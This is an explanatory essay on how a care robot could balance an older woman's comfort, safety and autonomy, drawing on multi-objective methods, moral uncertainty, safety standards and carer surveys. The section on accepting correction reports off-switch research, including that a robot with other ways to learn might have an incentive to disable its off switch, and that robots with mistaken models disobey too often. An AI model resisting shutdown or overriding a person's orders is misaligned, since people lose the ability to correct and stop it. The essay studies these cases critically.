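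A common alternative is the Chebyshev rule. It measures how far an option falls short of an ideal on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and judges the option by the largest result:

score(a) = maxᵢ wᵢ × |zᵢ − fᵢ(a)|

Here fᵢ(a) is option a's score on goal i, zᵢ is the ideal score and wᵢ is the weight. The robot chooses the option with the lowest result. With an ideal of 10 for every goal and every weight set to 1, walking alone gets 7, the accompanied walk 5 and fetching 8, so the robot offers its arm. In this case the rule is the same as choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the robot chooses walking alone. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) explains that such rules can find options that weighted sums miss.

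Both the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule can fail in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested them on a simulated treasure hunt with an inward-curving front. The Chebyshev rule found several solutions that the weighted sum struggled to find, but lost some of them during learning. A method that searched for the whole front, without reducing the goals to one number, found most of the solutions. The Chebyshev rule also needs an ideal point, which a robot may not know in advance, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026) updates an estimate of that point as the program learns. It also notes that most methods still use weighted sums because they are simple.

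Weighted sums are also popular because they fit the way reinforcement learning usually calculates the value of a situation, which is by adding the reward now to the value of what comes next. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) points out that this calculation doesn't work when the rule for combining goals isn't a weighted sum. *gTLO* (2022) notes that, under such a rule, combining the average scores can also give a different answer from averaging the combined scores.

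If the robot let Mrs Lind walk alone one night and fetched the tea the next, her average scores would be 6.5, 6.5 and 6. The lowest of these is 6, so alternating beats holding her arm every night, which scores 5. But if the robot takes the lowest score each night and then averages those, alternating scores only 2.5, while holding her arm still scores 5. Averaging over many nights makes sense for the risk of falling, but much less for autonomy, because letting her decide on Monday doesn't make up for overruling her on Tuesday.

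### Where the weights could come from

Engineers often choose the rules for combining comfort, safety and autonomy. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes self-driving cars whose software chooses a path by adding weighted costs for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

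Designers could ask future users instead. In *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, Menon, Carta and colleagues describe workshops in which teams of four to ten people invent situations where a robot's principles conflict. The teams swap situations and use a toy similar to Jenga to negotiate each principle's priority. One example is the loss of ability that can come from having a robot fetch things. Menon and colleagues expect people to agree on the principles more easily than on how to rank them. They warn that volunteers for such studies tend to be younger and better educated than the people who will need the robots. In one survey they cite, only 5% of respondents were over 55.

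Social care already has a larger source of weights, the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), which covers eight parts of life. According to *Feasibility, validity and reliability of the ASCOT-Proxy and ASCOT-Carer among unpaid carers*, these include personal comfort, personal safety and control over daily life, each with four levels from an ideal state to a high level of unmet need. Researchers found the weights by asking people to pick the best and worst items from lists of such states and combining the answers with time trade-offs. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* reports no substantive difference between the preferences of people who use social care and those of the general public. Shiroiwa, Moriyama and colleagues (2019) produced separate weights for Japan in *Development of Japanese utility weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit*.

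ASCOT shows that people can answer questions about these trade-offs, and its weights would be a better starting point than an engineer's guess. However, the weights describe average views about someone's whole situation, and Mrs Lind's view of one walk may be very different.

Weights also mean nothing without the scale they apply to. The robot gave walking alone 3 for safety, but a designer might object that Mrs Lind reaches the kitchen without a serious fall on 1,999 nights out of 2,000. The designer could score safety as 8 for walking alone, 9 for the accompanied walk and 10 for fetching the tea. Equal weights would then give totals of 22, 20 and 21, so the robot would let her walk alone instead of fetching the tea. The rule "safety at least 5, then most autonomy" would also switch to walking alone. Both choices would change even though the weights and the facts about her walk stayed the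 same. The robot should therefore ask Mrs Lind about particular changes, such as taking its arm every night to lower her chance of a serious fall this year by about 12 percentage points, rather than whether safety matters more to her than autonomy in general.

### When the goals share no common scale

Perhaps no scale for comparing comfort, safety and autonomy is correct. In a column for the New Statesman (2021), the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that AI treats values as if they were lengths or weights. We can't measure the pleasure of playing with a puppy in the same units as the joy of holding a newborn child. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit measures them, though some, including Wang, use the word for two options that aren't equal even though neither is better.

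In *Human in the Loop!*, options that Ruth Chang calls "on a par" are usually better than each other in different respects but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, like a career in medicine and one in architecture. She explained in a Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), that parity is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. A rule that gives each option a single number can't represent parity. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project she is now leading to build parity into AI systems.

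The usual test for incommensurable options is whether a small improvement to one of them settles the choice. Mrs Lind, for example, might still be undecided between walking alone and having her tea fetched if the hallway were slightly warmer. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) agree with Chang that we can compare very different goods, but point out that parity is not transitive. Suppose walking alone is on a par with fetched tea, and fetched tea is on a par with walking alone down a slightly warmer hallway. The warmer walk is still better than the colder one. A robot that treated "on a par" as "equal" would conclude that the two walks were equally good.

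Chang thinks that two options being on a par is no reason to choose between them by flipping a coin. People can instead commit themselves to one. In the example from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, which she wouldn't do by drifting into the relationship. Chang thinks machines can't make such commitments. If she is right, a robot could work out that two of Mrs Lind's options are on a par, but there would be no further fact for it to discover about which was best for her. Wang thinks it is fine to pick arbitrarily when the choice is minor, such as between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. A choice about one evening's tea might be equally minor, but a policy for every night probably isn't.

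People make these trade-offs every day. Someone who takes the stairs to keep fit gives up comfort for health, and someone who walks to the shops on an icy day accepts some danger for an outing. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, objected to Chang's column on the grounds that AI systems that learn from data weigh several complex possibilities at once, just as people do. Everyday trade-offs do show that comfort and autonomy can be compared, which Chang accepts, but people can make them without a fixed exchange rate. A person who went to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over, and Wang points out that her choice looks the same in all three cases.

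Wang suggests giving a machine many sets of weights, each a reasonable way to balance the goals. If they all favour the same option, the machine chooses it. If they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose comfort and safety have equal weight, and any weight for autonomy between 0.35 and 0.5 seems reasonable. Some of these weights favour fetching and others favour walking alone, so the robot would treat the choice as hard, even if the chair were made slightly more comfortable. If Mrs Lind's own answers put the weight for autonomy between 0.5 and 0.6, every set would favour letting her walk alone.

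This seems more honest than treating one exact set of weights as correct. It would be slower and need more computation, and Wang proposes it without testing it. It also has the same fault as weighted sums, because the accompanied walk would never get a vote. A robot that used this method to identify hard choices would need another way to find compromises.

Finding the Pareto front doesn't require weights, but it doesn't determine which option to choose. Wang gives the example of researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. They ruled out policies that did worse than another on some goals and no better on any, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. A front can also contain options that are plainly worse overall. If one option gave Mrs Lind a slightly softer cushion and another saved her from a burning kitchen, both could be on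 the front, because each would be better on one goal.

### Safety standards as hard constraints

Designers can take some limits from a published standard instead of relying on their own judgement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a safety standard for robots that help people in daily life, ISO 13482. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servants, robots that assist people physically and robots that carry them. It requires manufacturers to eliminate the hazards of using these robots or reduce the risks to "an acceptable level".

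The draft second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds some on cybersecurity. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as awaiting final approval, with the 2014 edition in force. The certification company Intertek already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*.

ISO has published the draft's contents, which include collisions, stability, speed, force and mental stress. These are good subjects for hard constraints. If the robot could stop Mrs Lind from falling only by gripping harder than its force limit allows, it should not offer to catch her and should compare only the remaining options. But even these limits may be uncertain. When ISO published the first edition, there was no complete, internationally recognised set of figures for how hard a robot could hit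 someone before causing pain or injury.

The standard helps much less with risks that Mrs Lind chooses to take. It deals with hazards associated with using the robot, but if she walks alone while the robot stays still, the danger comes mainly from her own unsteadiness. The draft's clause "Autonomous decisions and actions" is about the robot's autonomy, and none of the draft's headings concerns a user who knowingly accepts a risk. The draft also defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits, so meeting the standard would not show that Mrs Lind had agreed to let the robot hold her arm.

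A manufacturer could therefore satisfy every clause of the standard and still sell a robot that kept Mrs Lind in her chair. The standard does not support keeping her there, because it sets no minimum score for protection from falls in her table. The limit of 5 was a judgement about how much risk she may take, and someone has to defend it on other grounds.

Standards also leave gaps between kinds of robot. ISO 13482, for example, excludes medical devices. Another ISO group is writing rules for industrial robots, including humanoids, that fall over if they lose power, and expects to publish them around May 2028. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, says humanoids sit on the boundary between the existing industrial and service standards. She also says that standards aren't laws, but companies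 in effect have to follow them when customers or regulators demand certification.

### Designing the conflict away

All four rules take the table as given, but a designer can sometimes change it. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon reviewed 115 studies of values in medical AI and found 44 different conflicts (*Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*). The most common, in 16 papers, was between accuracy and transparency. Autonomy and safety also conflicted, as in a device that helps people with dementia find their way around a city. If it gives them more freedom, they may get lost or walk into traffic, but if it guides every step, they lose some control over the journey.

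Conflicts can arise within one person, between people or groups, or from disagreement about what a value means. Mrs Lind has an internal conflict if she wants both to be safe and to walk alone. She has a conflict with her daughter if the daughter cares more about safety. If they disagree about what "privacy" means, one might want the robot to stay out of the bedroom, while the other might want it to store no recordings.

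Some of the studies use an ethical theory, such as the capability approach, to decide which value should take priority in a conflict. Others gather evidence about what people value, for instance from a citizens' jury that learns about the subject and deliberates. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon argue that people who reject the theory have no reason to accept its answer, and that learning what people value doesn't show that they are right to value it. They think researchers could combine the two methods.

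They also describe two ways to avoid the conflict. One is to ask whether somebody wants a value only as a means to something else. If hospitals want an explainable system only to hold someone accountable for mistakes, better procedures might provide that accountability without the explanations. Likewise, if Mrs Lind's daughter wants the robot to hold her mother's arm only to prevent a broken hip, a clear floor, a handrail and a good light might give much of the same protection. This fails when people want both of the conflicting values for their own sake. A designer may also wrongly assume that a value is always a means because it was one in an earlier case. Mrs Lind may want to make her own tea partly for the exercise, but an exercise class won't replace it if she also wants to do things for herself.

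The other way is to build in flexible settings, so that users can choose more protection or more freedom. This works well when people want different things from their own robots. It doesn't help when one person wants two things that the robot can't provide together. A separate setting for Mrs Lind's daughter wouldn't help either, because the robot can apply only one setting when Mrs Lind stands up.

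Changing the hallway looks more promising. If a heater, a handrail and a night light raised the scores for walking alone from 4 for comfort and 3 for safety to 6 for each, with autonomy still at 10, walking alone would match the accompanied walk on comfort and safety and beat it on autonomy. It would rank first with equal weights, with 22 points against 21 for fetching the tea. It would also rank first with weights of 0.2 for comfort, 0.3 for safety and 0.5 for autonomy, under "safety at least 5, then most autonomy", and under the rule that picks the option with the highest minimum score. The robot would still fetch the tea only under a priority order that put comfort or safety first.

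## When the robot should ask, wait or call someone

The robot will sometimes not know what is best for Mrs Lind, even with a handrail and a good light in the hallway. It may be unsure of the facts, such as whether the hall floor is wet, or unsure whether she wants the walk itself or only the tea. Its designers may also be unsure which account of welfare is right.

The robot can look at the floor and ask Mrs Lind whether she wants the walk. But neither will show whether her welfare consists in getting what she prefers, in how she feels, or in goods such as health. The robot can also waste a lot of effort gathering the wrong evidence. A year of counting her stumbles would improve its estimate of the danger but wouldn't show whether she likes walking to the kitchen.

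### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Philosophers discuss a similar problem called moral uncertainty, which is being unsure about basic moral principles even when the facts are clear. Their proposals can also apply to welfare. Suppose Mrs Lind has a heavy cold, the hallway is freezing, and she is determined to walk alone. A designer gives each theory of welfare a probability and scores the options according to that theory. The objective-goods theory here gives most weight to health.

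| | Preference satisfaction (40%) | Felt wellbeing (35%) | Objective goods (25%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let her walk alone | **10** | 4 | 3 | 6.15 |
| Walk beside her, holding her arm | 8 | 7 | 7 | **7.40** |
| Fetch the tea | 1 | **8** | **8** | 5.20 |

The simplest proposal is to follow the most likely theory, which here means letting Mrs Lind walk alone. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how finely one divides the theories. If the designer split the preference theory into two versions, one about actual preferences and one about informed preferences, each might get a 20% probability. Felt wellbeing would then be the most likely theory, and the robot would fetch the tea even though nothing about Mrs Lind had changed.

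If the robot instead chose the option most likely to be best, it would ignore how much better or worse each option is. It would fetch, because fetching is best on two theories with a combined probability of 60%. But fetching beats the arm by only one point on those theories and loses to it by seven on the other.

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend a rule that takes the stakes into account. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. The rule works like expected utility, with theories in place of possible outcomes. The robot offers its arm because that option has the highest total in the last column.

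The arm is not the best option on any of the three theories, but it can still be the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows why. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first will relieve it without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

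Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject this approach because they think that what someone ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. Even if they are right, a designer can't program a robot to follow the true theory of welfare without knowing which theory is true.

### Comparing values across theories

The expected values in the table assume that a point is worth the same on every theory. If a point on the preference theory were worth three on the others, walking alone would have the higher expected value, 14.15 to 13.8. It is hard to say what could make one exchange rate correct.

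One reply is to look for common ground between the theories. Someone unsure whether only pleasure is good for people, or friendship too, can count an hour of pleasure the same on both theories and then add the value of friendship on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this works only for theories that already overlap. Another reply is that all theories use one universal scale. But then two theories could rank every option identically and differ only in their units, and no evidence could favour one over the other.

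A designer could also rescale the scores so that the worst option on each theory scores 0 and the best scores 1. The arm then gets 0.77, fetching 0.60 and walking alone 0.40. But if the robot rescales the scores for each choice separately, a theory on which the choice hardly matters gets as much influence as one on which it matters a great deal. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes asking how much a person would desire an option, supposing that a theory were true. This puts all the answers on one person's scale. For the robot, that person should presumably be Mrs Lind, not the designer.

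These replies have not ended the dispute. *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (Côté, 2023) argues that the quantity is undefined under minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. But avoiding comparisons between moral theories also causes problems. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson) shows that following the likeliest theory can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory one finds at all plausible, and that several other rules have the same fault.

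The problem is probably easier for welfare than for morality as a whole, because all three theories are about what is good for the same person. A designer could assign the same value under each theory to an evening that Mrs Lind wanted, enjoyed and spent with friends. That choice is still somewhat arbitrary, but it is better than converting between the theories in a way that nobody has examined.

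### Letting the theories bargain

Bostrom (2009) suggested handling moral uncertainty like a parliament, though he called this a metaphor and not an exact solution. In Newberry and Ord's version, each moral theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

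For Mrs Lind's cold night, 40 of 100 delegates represent the preference theory, 35 the felt-wellbeing theory and 25 the objective-goods theory. If they all vote for their favourites, they expect a 40% chance that she walks alone and a 60% chance that the robot fetches the tea. This lottery is worth 4.6 on the preference theory (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1), 6.4 on the felt-wellbeing theory and 6 on the objective-goods theory. The arm is worth 8, 7 and 7 respectively, so all the delegates do better by agreeing on it. Each group compares the arm with the lottery on its own theory, so they need no exchange rate between theories.

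If the arm scored below 4.6 on the preference theory, that theory's delegates would prefer the lottery and the bargain would fail. All the delegates would then vote for their favourites, and the robot would fetch the tea by 60 votes to 40.

A parliament's votes can also contradict each other. With three equally likely theories, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer walking alone to the arm, two-thirds the arm to fetching, and two-thirds fetching to walking alone. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. Putting every future decision to a single vote would remove it, but nobody could work out the result. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies voting to machines that learn, cites a more general problem, the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem. It shows that a voting rule without any element of chance must either let one theory decide everything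 or break one of two reasonable conditions: that an option every theory prefers to another should rank above it, and that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace the parliament with a market. Each theory owns a share of the resources and trades only if it gains. For two theories, the agreed option a is the one that maximises:

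(V₁(a) − V₁(d)) × (V₂(a) − V₂(d))

V₁ and V₂ are the two theories' scores, and d is what happens if there is no deal. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. An unlikely theory therefore can't dominate the decision just by assigning enormous stakes, which is a serious danger when maximising expected value. The market works better for things a robot can divide, such as an hour split between exercises and conversation, than for a choice between holding an arm and letting go.

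The robot often needs none of this, because the theories agree. If Mrs Lind doesn't mind the hall light, turning it on is at least as good on all three theories. If she had no cold and would be glad of company, all three would probably favour the accompanied walk. The designer should look for such options first. Asking Mrs Lind can help find them, since her answer changes the preference scores and may give some indication of how she would feel.

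### What a question is worth

Suppose the cold has gone, and Mrs Lind would accept either the robot's arm or tea in her chair. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that she wants the walk itself and a 0.4 probability that she wants only the tea.

| | She wants the walk (0.6) | She wants only the tea (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk beside her | 10 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Fetch the tea | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
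| Ask, then do what she wants | 10 | 9 | **9.6** |

If the robot acts at once, the highest expected value it can achieve is 8. Asking first gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so asking is better if the interruption lowers that value by less than 1.6.

Asking helps less when the robot can already guess the answer. If the probability that she wants the walk is 0.95, asking gains only 0.2. The gain is largest, at 2.4, when the probability is 0.4, because the two actions then look equally good. Once the robot has learned her habits, it would be a mistake to ask the same question every night. Annoyance also builds up, so the hundredth question may bother her much more than the first.

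People don't always give accurate answers. If Mrs Lind's answer matched what she wanted only 80% of the time, asking would give 8.56, and the gain would fall from 1.6 to 0.56. A leading question can be worse than not asking. Suppose the robot asks "Shall I fetch it, to save you the trouble?" When she wants only the tea, she always says yes. When she wants the walk, she still says yes half the time, to please the robot or avoid a fuss. A robot that believed every yes would average 7.8, less than if it hadn't asked. "Would you like to walk, or shall I bring it?" is a better question, though the order of the choices may still influence her.

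The calculation also treats her answer only as information. But if she says "I'll go by myself", she has made a decision, and it isn't one of the two options in the table. The robot shouldn't discard her answer because its designer didn't anticipate it. It also shouldn't ask her a question when it is going to ignore the reply, since pretending to offer a choice is likely to annoy her more than an honest refusal.

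Questions can also catch mistakes. Heitzig and Potham contrast a robot that maximises simple empowerment with one that also tries to increase people's power but allows for human mistakes. Only the second has a reason to ask for confirmation. If Mrs Lind told the robot to throw out all her medicines when she meant only the empty boxes, asking "All of them?" would be worth the interruption.

### Why an unsure robot should accept correction

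The same reasoning applies in an assistance game, where a robot shares a person's goals without knowing exactly what they are. It gives the robot a reason to let her stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. If she always decides correctly by her own standards, waiting is never worse than acting, because she lets the robot continue when its plan is good for her and stops it when the plan is bad.

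Suppose the robot is about to take Mrs Lind's arm. Compared with keeping still, taking it is worth 4 to her if she would welcome it and −6 if she would hate it.

| | Take her arm at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure she would welcome it | 1.0 | **2.8** | 2.34 |
| 95% sure she would welcome it | 3.5 | **3.8** | 3.39 |

If the robot is 70% sure of what she wants, waiting is better even if she sometimes errs. If it is 95% sure and thinks she errs one time in ten, it does better, by its own estimate, to take her arm without waiting. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of what she wants or less confident in her judgement. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is somewhat uncertain, but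 the paper doesn't claim that uncertainty is enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. They add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. Mrs Lind's unsteady legs are therefore no reason to ignore her, although her confusion at night might be.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too hesitant to be much use. In the game, the robot can learn only from the person's use of the switch. If it could learn in some other way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

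*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from a long series of her orders. If the robot's model of her is right and she sometimes gives bad orders, the best robot does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

But the robot's model of what a person wants may be wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left out some of the features the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, if Mrs Lind's robot knows about warmth, speed and falls but not about her pride in managing alone, her refusals will look like mistakes. Adding irrelevant features did less harm and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot always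 obeys while checking whether its model can make sense of the person's orders. If it often can't, the robot should go on obeying. They recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

This is good advice, but it still makes her control depend on the robot's estimates. If the decision about her arm is hers, the robot should let go when she tells it to, even if it is 99.9% sure she would be better off held. It could promise this in advance. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with their objective to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. Mrs Lind might be more willing to try the arm if she knew that one word would make the robot let go.

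### Choosing actions that leave room to change course

Sometimes Mrs Lind will mumble, or be halfway to the door before the robot can ask. The robot then has a reason to prefer an action it can reverse if that action turns out to be wrong.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the hall light | Switch it off | She is more awake than she wanted to be |
| Walk within reach without touching her | Step back | She feels watched |
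| Hold her arm | Let go | A fright or a bruise |
| Ring her daughter | Ring again to explain | The daughter knows, and is worried |

Walking within reach of her seems the best of these options when the robot is unsure whether to offer its arm. If she stretches out a hand, the robot can support her a moment later, and if she waves it away, it has intruded on her very little.

Waiting can also lead to irreversible harm, such as a broken hip. If a woman is sitting on the edge of her bed, waiting thirty seconds for her answer does almost no harm, but if she is already stepping towards a puddle, the robot should warn her at once. Small reversible actions can also add up to irreversible harm. For example, if the robot fetches her tea for months, she could lose the strength to walk.

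### Calling a relative or an ambulance

A call to Mrs Lind's daughter is hard to undo. Once the daughter knows about a stumble, she may press her mother to stop walking at night or to move into a home. Mrs Lind may have had good reasons for not telling her. The robot also learns things that no visitor would, such as how often Mrs Lind gets up and what she says when she is confused, so it could reveal much of her private life while trying to keep her safe.

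These reports could also make her less safe. If Mrs Lind found out that the robot told her daughter about every stumble, she might hide her stumbles or switch the robot off at night. If she had been accepting its arm until then, switching it off would raise her chance of a serious fall from 1 in 10,000 a night to 1 in 2,000, based on the earlier figures. Reporting repeated refusals of help could also make her less safe, because it would give her a reason to stop answering honestly.

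False alarms are another problem. Suppose Mrs Lind has a serious fall once in 2,000 nights, but the robot mistakes some other noise for one every 100 nights. It would ring her daughter by mistake 20 times for every real fall. If it first asked "Are you all right?" and Mrs Lind replied on 19 of those 20 nights, it would ring her daughter by mistake only once.

The robot should call for help if the person asks for it or doesn't respond after an apparent fall, since she may be unable to reach a telephone. If she may be seriously hurt, it shouldn't spend long repeatedly asking whether she is all right. For less urgent matters, she could decide in advance whom it may call and about what. The robot should tell her that it is calling and share only what the other person needs in order to help. For example, it could tell her daughter, "Your mother has fallen and can't get up," without mentioning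 how often she has refused its help.

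## What older people and carers want the robot to do

Mrs Lind can tell her robot whom it may call and when, but the manufacturer has to choose its default settings before knowing anything about her. The manufacturer could base them on what older people and carers want. Researchers have mostly studied this by describing a conflict between a robot's user and somebody else, then asking what the robot should do.

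### Four conflicts at home

Draper and Sorell wanted to know whether other people shared their view that autonomy normally comes first (*Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, 2016). With partners in ACCOMPANY, the project behind their earlier framework, they organised 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were 55 older people, 30 unpaid carers such as relatives, and 38 paid carers (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*). The groups discussed four invented users of the Care-O-bot.

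| | What the user wants | What somebody else wants |
|---|---|---|
| Marie, 78, has leg ulcers | To stay in her chair while the robot brings her drinks | Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drinks back |
| Frank, 89, talks about fishing with one old friend | To be left alone about making new friends | His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum |
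| Nina, 70, has been rude to her carers since a stroke | A robot that does what she asks, however she asks | Whoever set up the robot wants her to say please before it helps |
| Louis, 75, falls about once a week | To deal with his falls himself and play poker online | His daughters-in-law want an alert whenever he falls, and no access to the poker site |

Marie's situation is almost the reverse of Mrs Lind's. Marie would rather have her drinks fetched, but her nurse wants her to walk.

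Participants tried to give something to both sides. Older people looked for compromises, relatives relied on persuasion, and paid carers talked about negotiating. For example, Marie could choose when to walk so she didn't miss a favourite television programme. Frank's daughter could give him "just a taste" of the forum and drop the idea if he disliked it. If no compromise worked, older participants tended to think the user's wishes should prevail. Relatives accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers accepted that they couldn't force a settlement, but were less willing to make concessions.

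Some of this persuasion was closer to trickery. One French participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button, so that Frank would come across the forum as if by chance. A robot that did this would deceive him, much as it would deceive Mrs Lind by saying that the kettle was broken. But most participants wanted a person to do the persuading, because they doubted that a robot could explain, listen and adapt as a good carer does. Some worried that the robot would nag Marie until she gave in, or keep refusing to fetch her water until she became dehydrated.

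People also judged the robot by the role they imagined for it. They expected a robot servant to do as it was told. But when they thought of the robot as part of the health service, some objected to it helping Louis gamble, since a nurse wouldn't suggest a game of poker. Others argued that if Marie had agreed to have a robot meant to get her walking, she should cooperate with it, and that whoever paid for it could take it away if she didn't. This argument depends on whether she was free to refuse the robot. One older British participant assumed that Marie hadn't had to choose between the robot and a care home, while a British relative wanted users to sign an agreement to have the robot instead of going into a care home.

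### When safety came before autonomy

Falls were the main exception to putting autonomy first. The prevailing view in every group was that the robot should call for help if Louis couldn't get up, even if he had told it not to. Participants would let him choose, within limits, how long it waited and whom it called. One Dutch carer suggested waiting ten minutes, but the groups did not agree on an exact time.

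Draper and Sorell conclude that safety may matter more than they had supposed. The case of Louis is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because he objects only to his relatives rushing round every time he falls, when he can usually get up by himself. He recently spent hours on the floor and got a bladder infection, and he doesn't say he would rather do that than have someone called. An alert sent if he is still down after ten minutes would meet his objection and still get him help. A better test of whether people put safety first would be the case of a user who had thought about lying there all night and still wanted nobody called.

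The groups' support for autonomy should also be interpreted with some caution, because Draper and Sorell wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between the six values in their own framework, then searched the transcripts for those values. They accept that this almost certainly biased the results. They also didn't count how many people held each view, so the study shows how people reason about such conflicts but not how common each opinion is.

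### Walking to therapy in a Swiss nursing home

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot that would remind nursing-home residents about therapy and walk there with them. They interviewed 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Participants chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks and explained their choices.

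People mentioned competence most often, and safety much more often than autonomy. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that people worried about safety throughout the journey, but mostly mentioned autonomy when a resident refused to go. Using the number of mentions as weights in a weighted sum would be a mistake, because a value that matters at only one moment may still be decisive then.

Everyone agreed that a resident could refuse therapy, but all the groups except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. *What helps, what hinders?* reports that participants in focus groups about a robot in group therapy for people with dementia were also concerned about the respectful handling of refusal.

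Residents and caregivers disagreed more about whether residents could walk back alone. Residents wanted to choose, but caregivers feared that some of them couldn't judge the danger, and one caregiver said that safety came first. Some residents had reasons other than independence. One didn't want to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. The robot could tell the second resident that it doesn't get tired, and she might then be glad of its company.

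Zhong and Schmiedel suggest the robot should negotiate with the resident, accept her decision, and then notify staff so they can intervene if necessary. This stops the robot from overruling her but makes it easier for a caregiver to do so. They also propose that when a resident seems unwell, the robot should ask for her consent before telling staff. It is unclear why the robot should need her consent to report that she feels ill but not that she has refused therapy.

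### Filming, medicine and alcohol

*A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presented two dilemmas to 22 South Korean care workers and 25 medical staff, including nurses. In one, Mr A has nearly fallen twice and lets a robot monitor him in the bathroom, but not while he undresses. In the other, Mr K refuses his lunchtime medicine because it makes him very sleepy. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

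| Question | Care workers' average | Medical staff's average |
|---|---|---|
| Should the robot stop filming as soon as the person asks? (7 = immediately) | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Does detecting falls matter more than privacy? (7 = detecting falls matters more) | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| Should the robot stop prompting as soon as the person refuses medicine? (7 = strongly agree) | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| Should it stop after about three prompts? (7 = strongly agree) | 4.82 | 4.80 |

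The two groups differed over filming but hardly at all over medicine. Their averages hide a lot of disagreement, however. On the last question, the standard deviation of the care workers' answers was about 2.5, when the largest possible on this scale is about 3. (The published table seems to give variances under the heading of standard deviations, because only variances fit its test results.)

Kim and colleagues based their robot's rules on care workers' answers because the robot would take over part of the care workers' job. But the dilemmas are about what older people may refuse, and the team didn't ask any older people. To protect privacy, they had the robot work out the positions of a person's joints without storing any pictures. This would prevent anyone from seeing a film of Mr A undressing, but the robot would still monitor him while he undressed, which he didn't want.

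An online survey in the United States used a similar case, in which a patient called Annie refuses medicine that would prevent an illness. The researchers varied the illness from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia, and 223 people chose which of 12 robot responses they would allow. They largely agreed that the robot could repeat its request and that it should never restrain her. For the three most serious illnesses, they accepted telling her doctor or a person she trusted. For the four mildest, most people rejected penalties such as turning off her television. But only about half of the combinations of illness and response had agreement from at least three-quarters of participants. Some may have imagined that Annie was already ill and unable to decide, which would make interference easier to justify.

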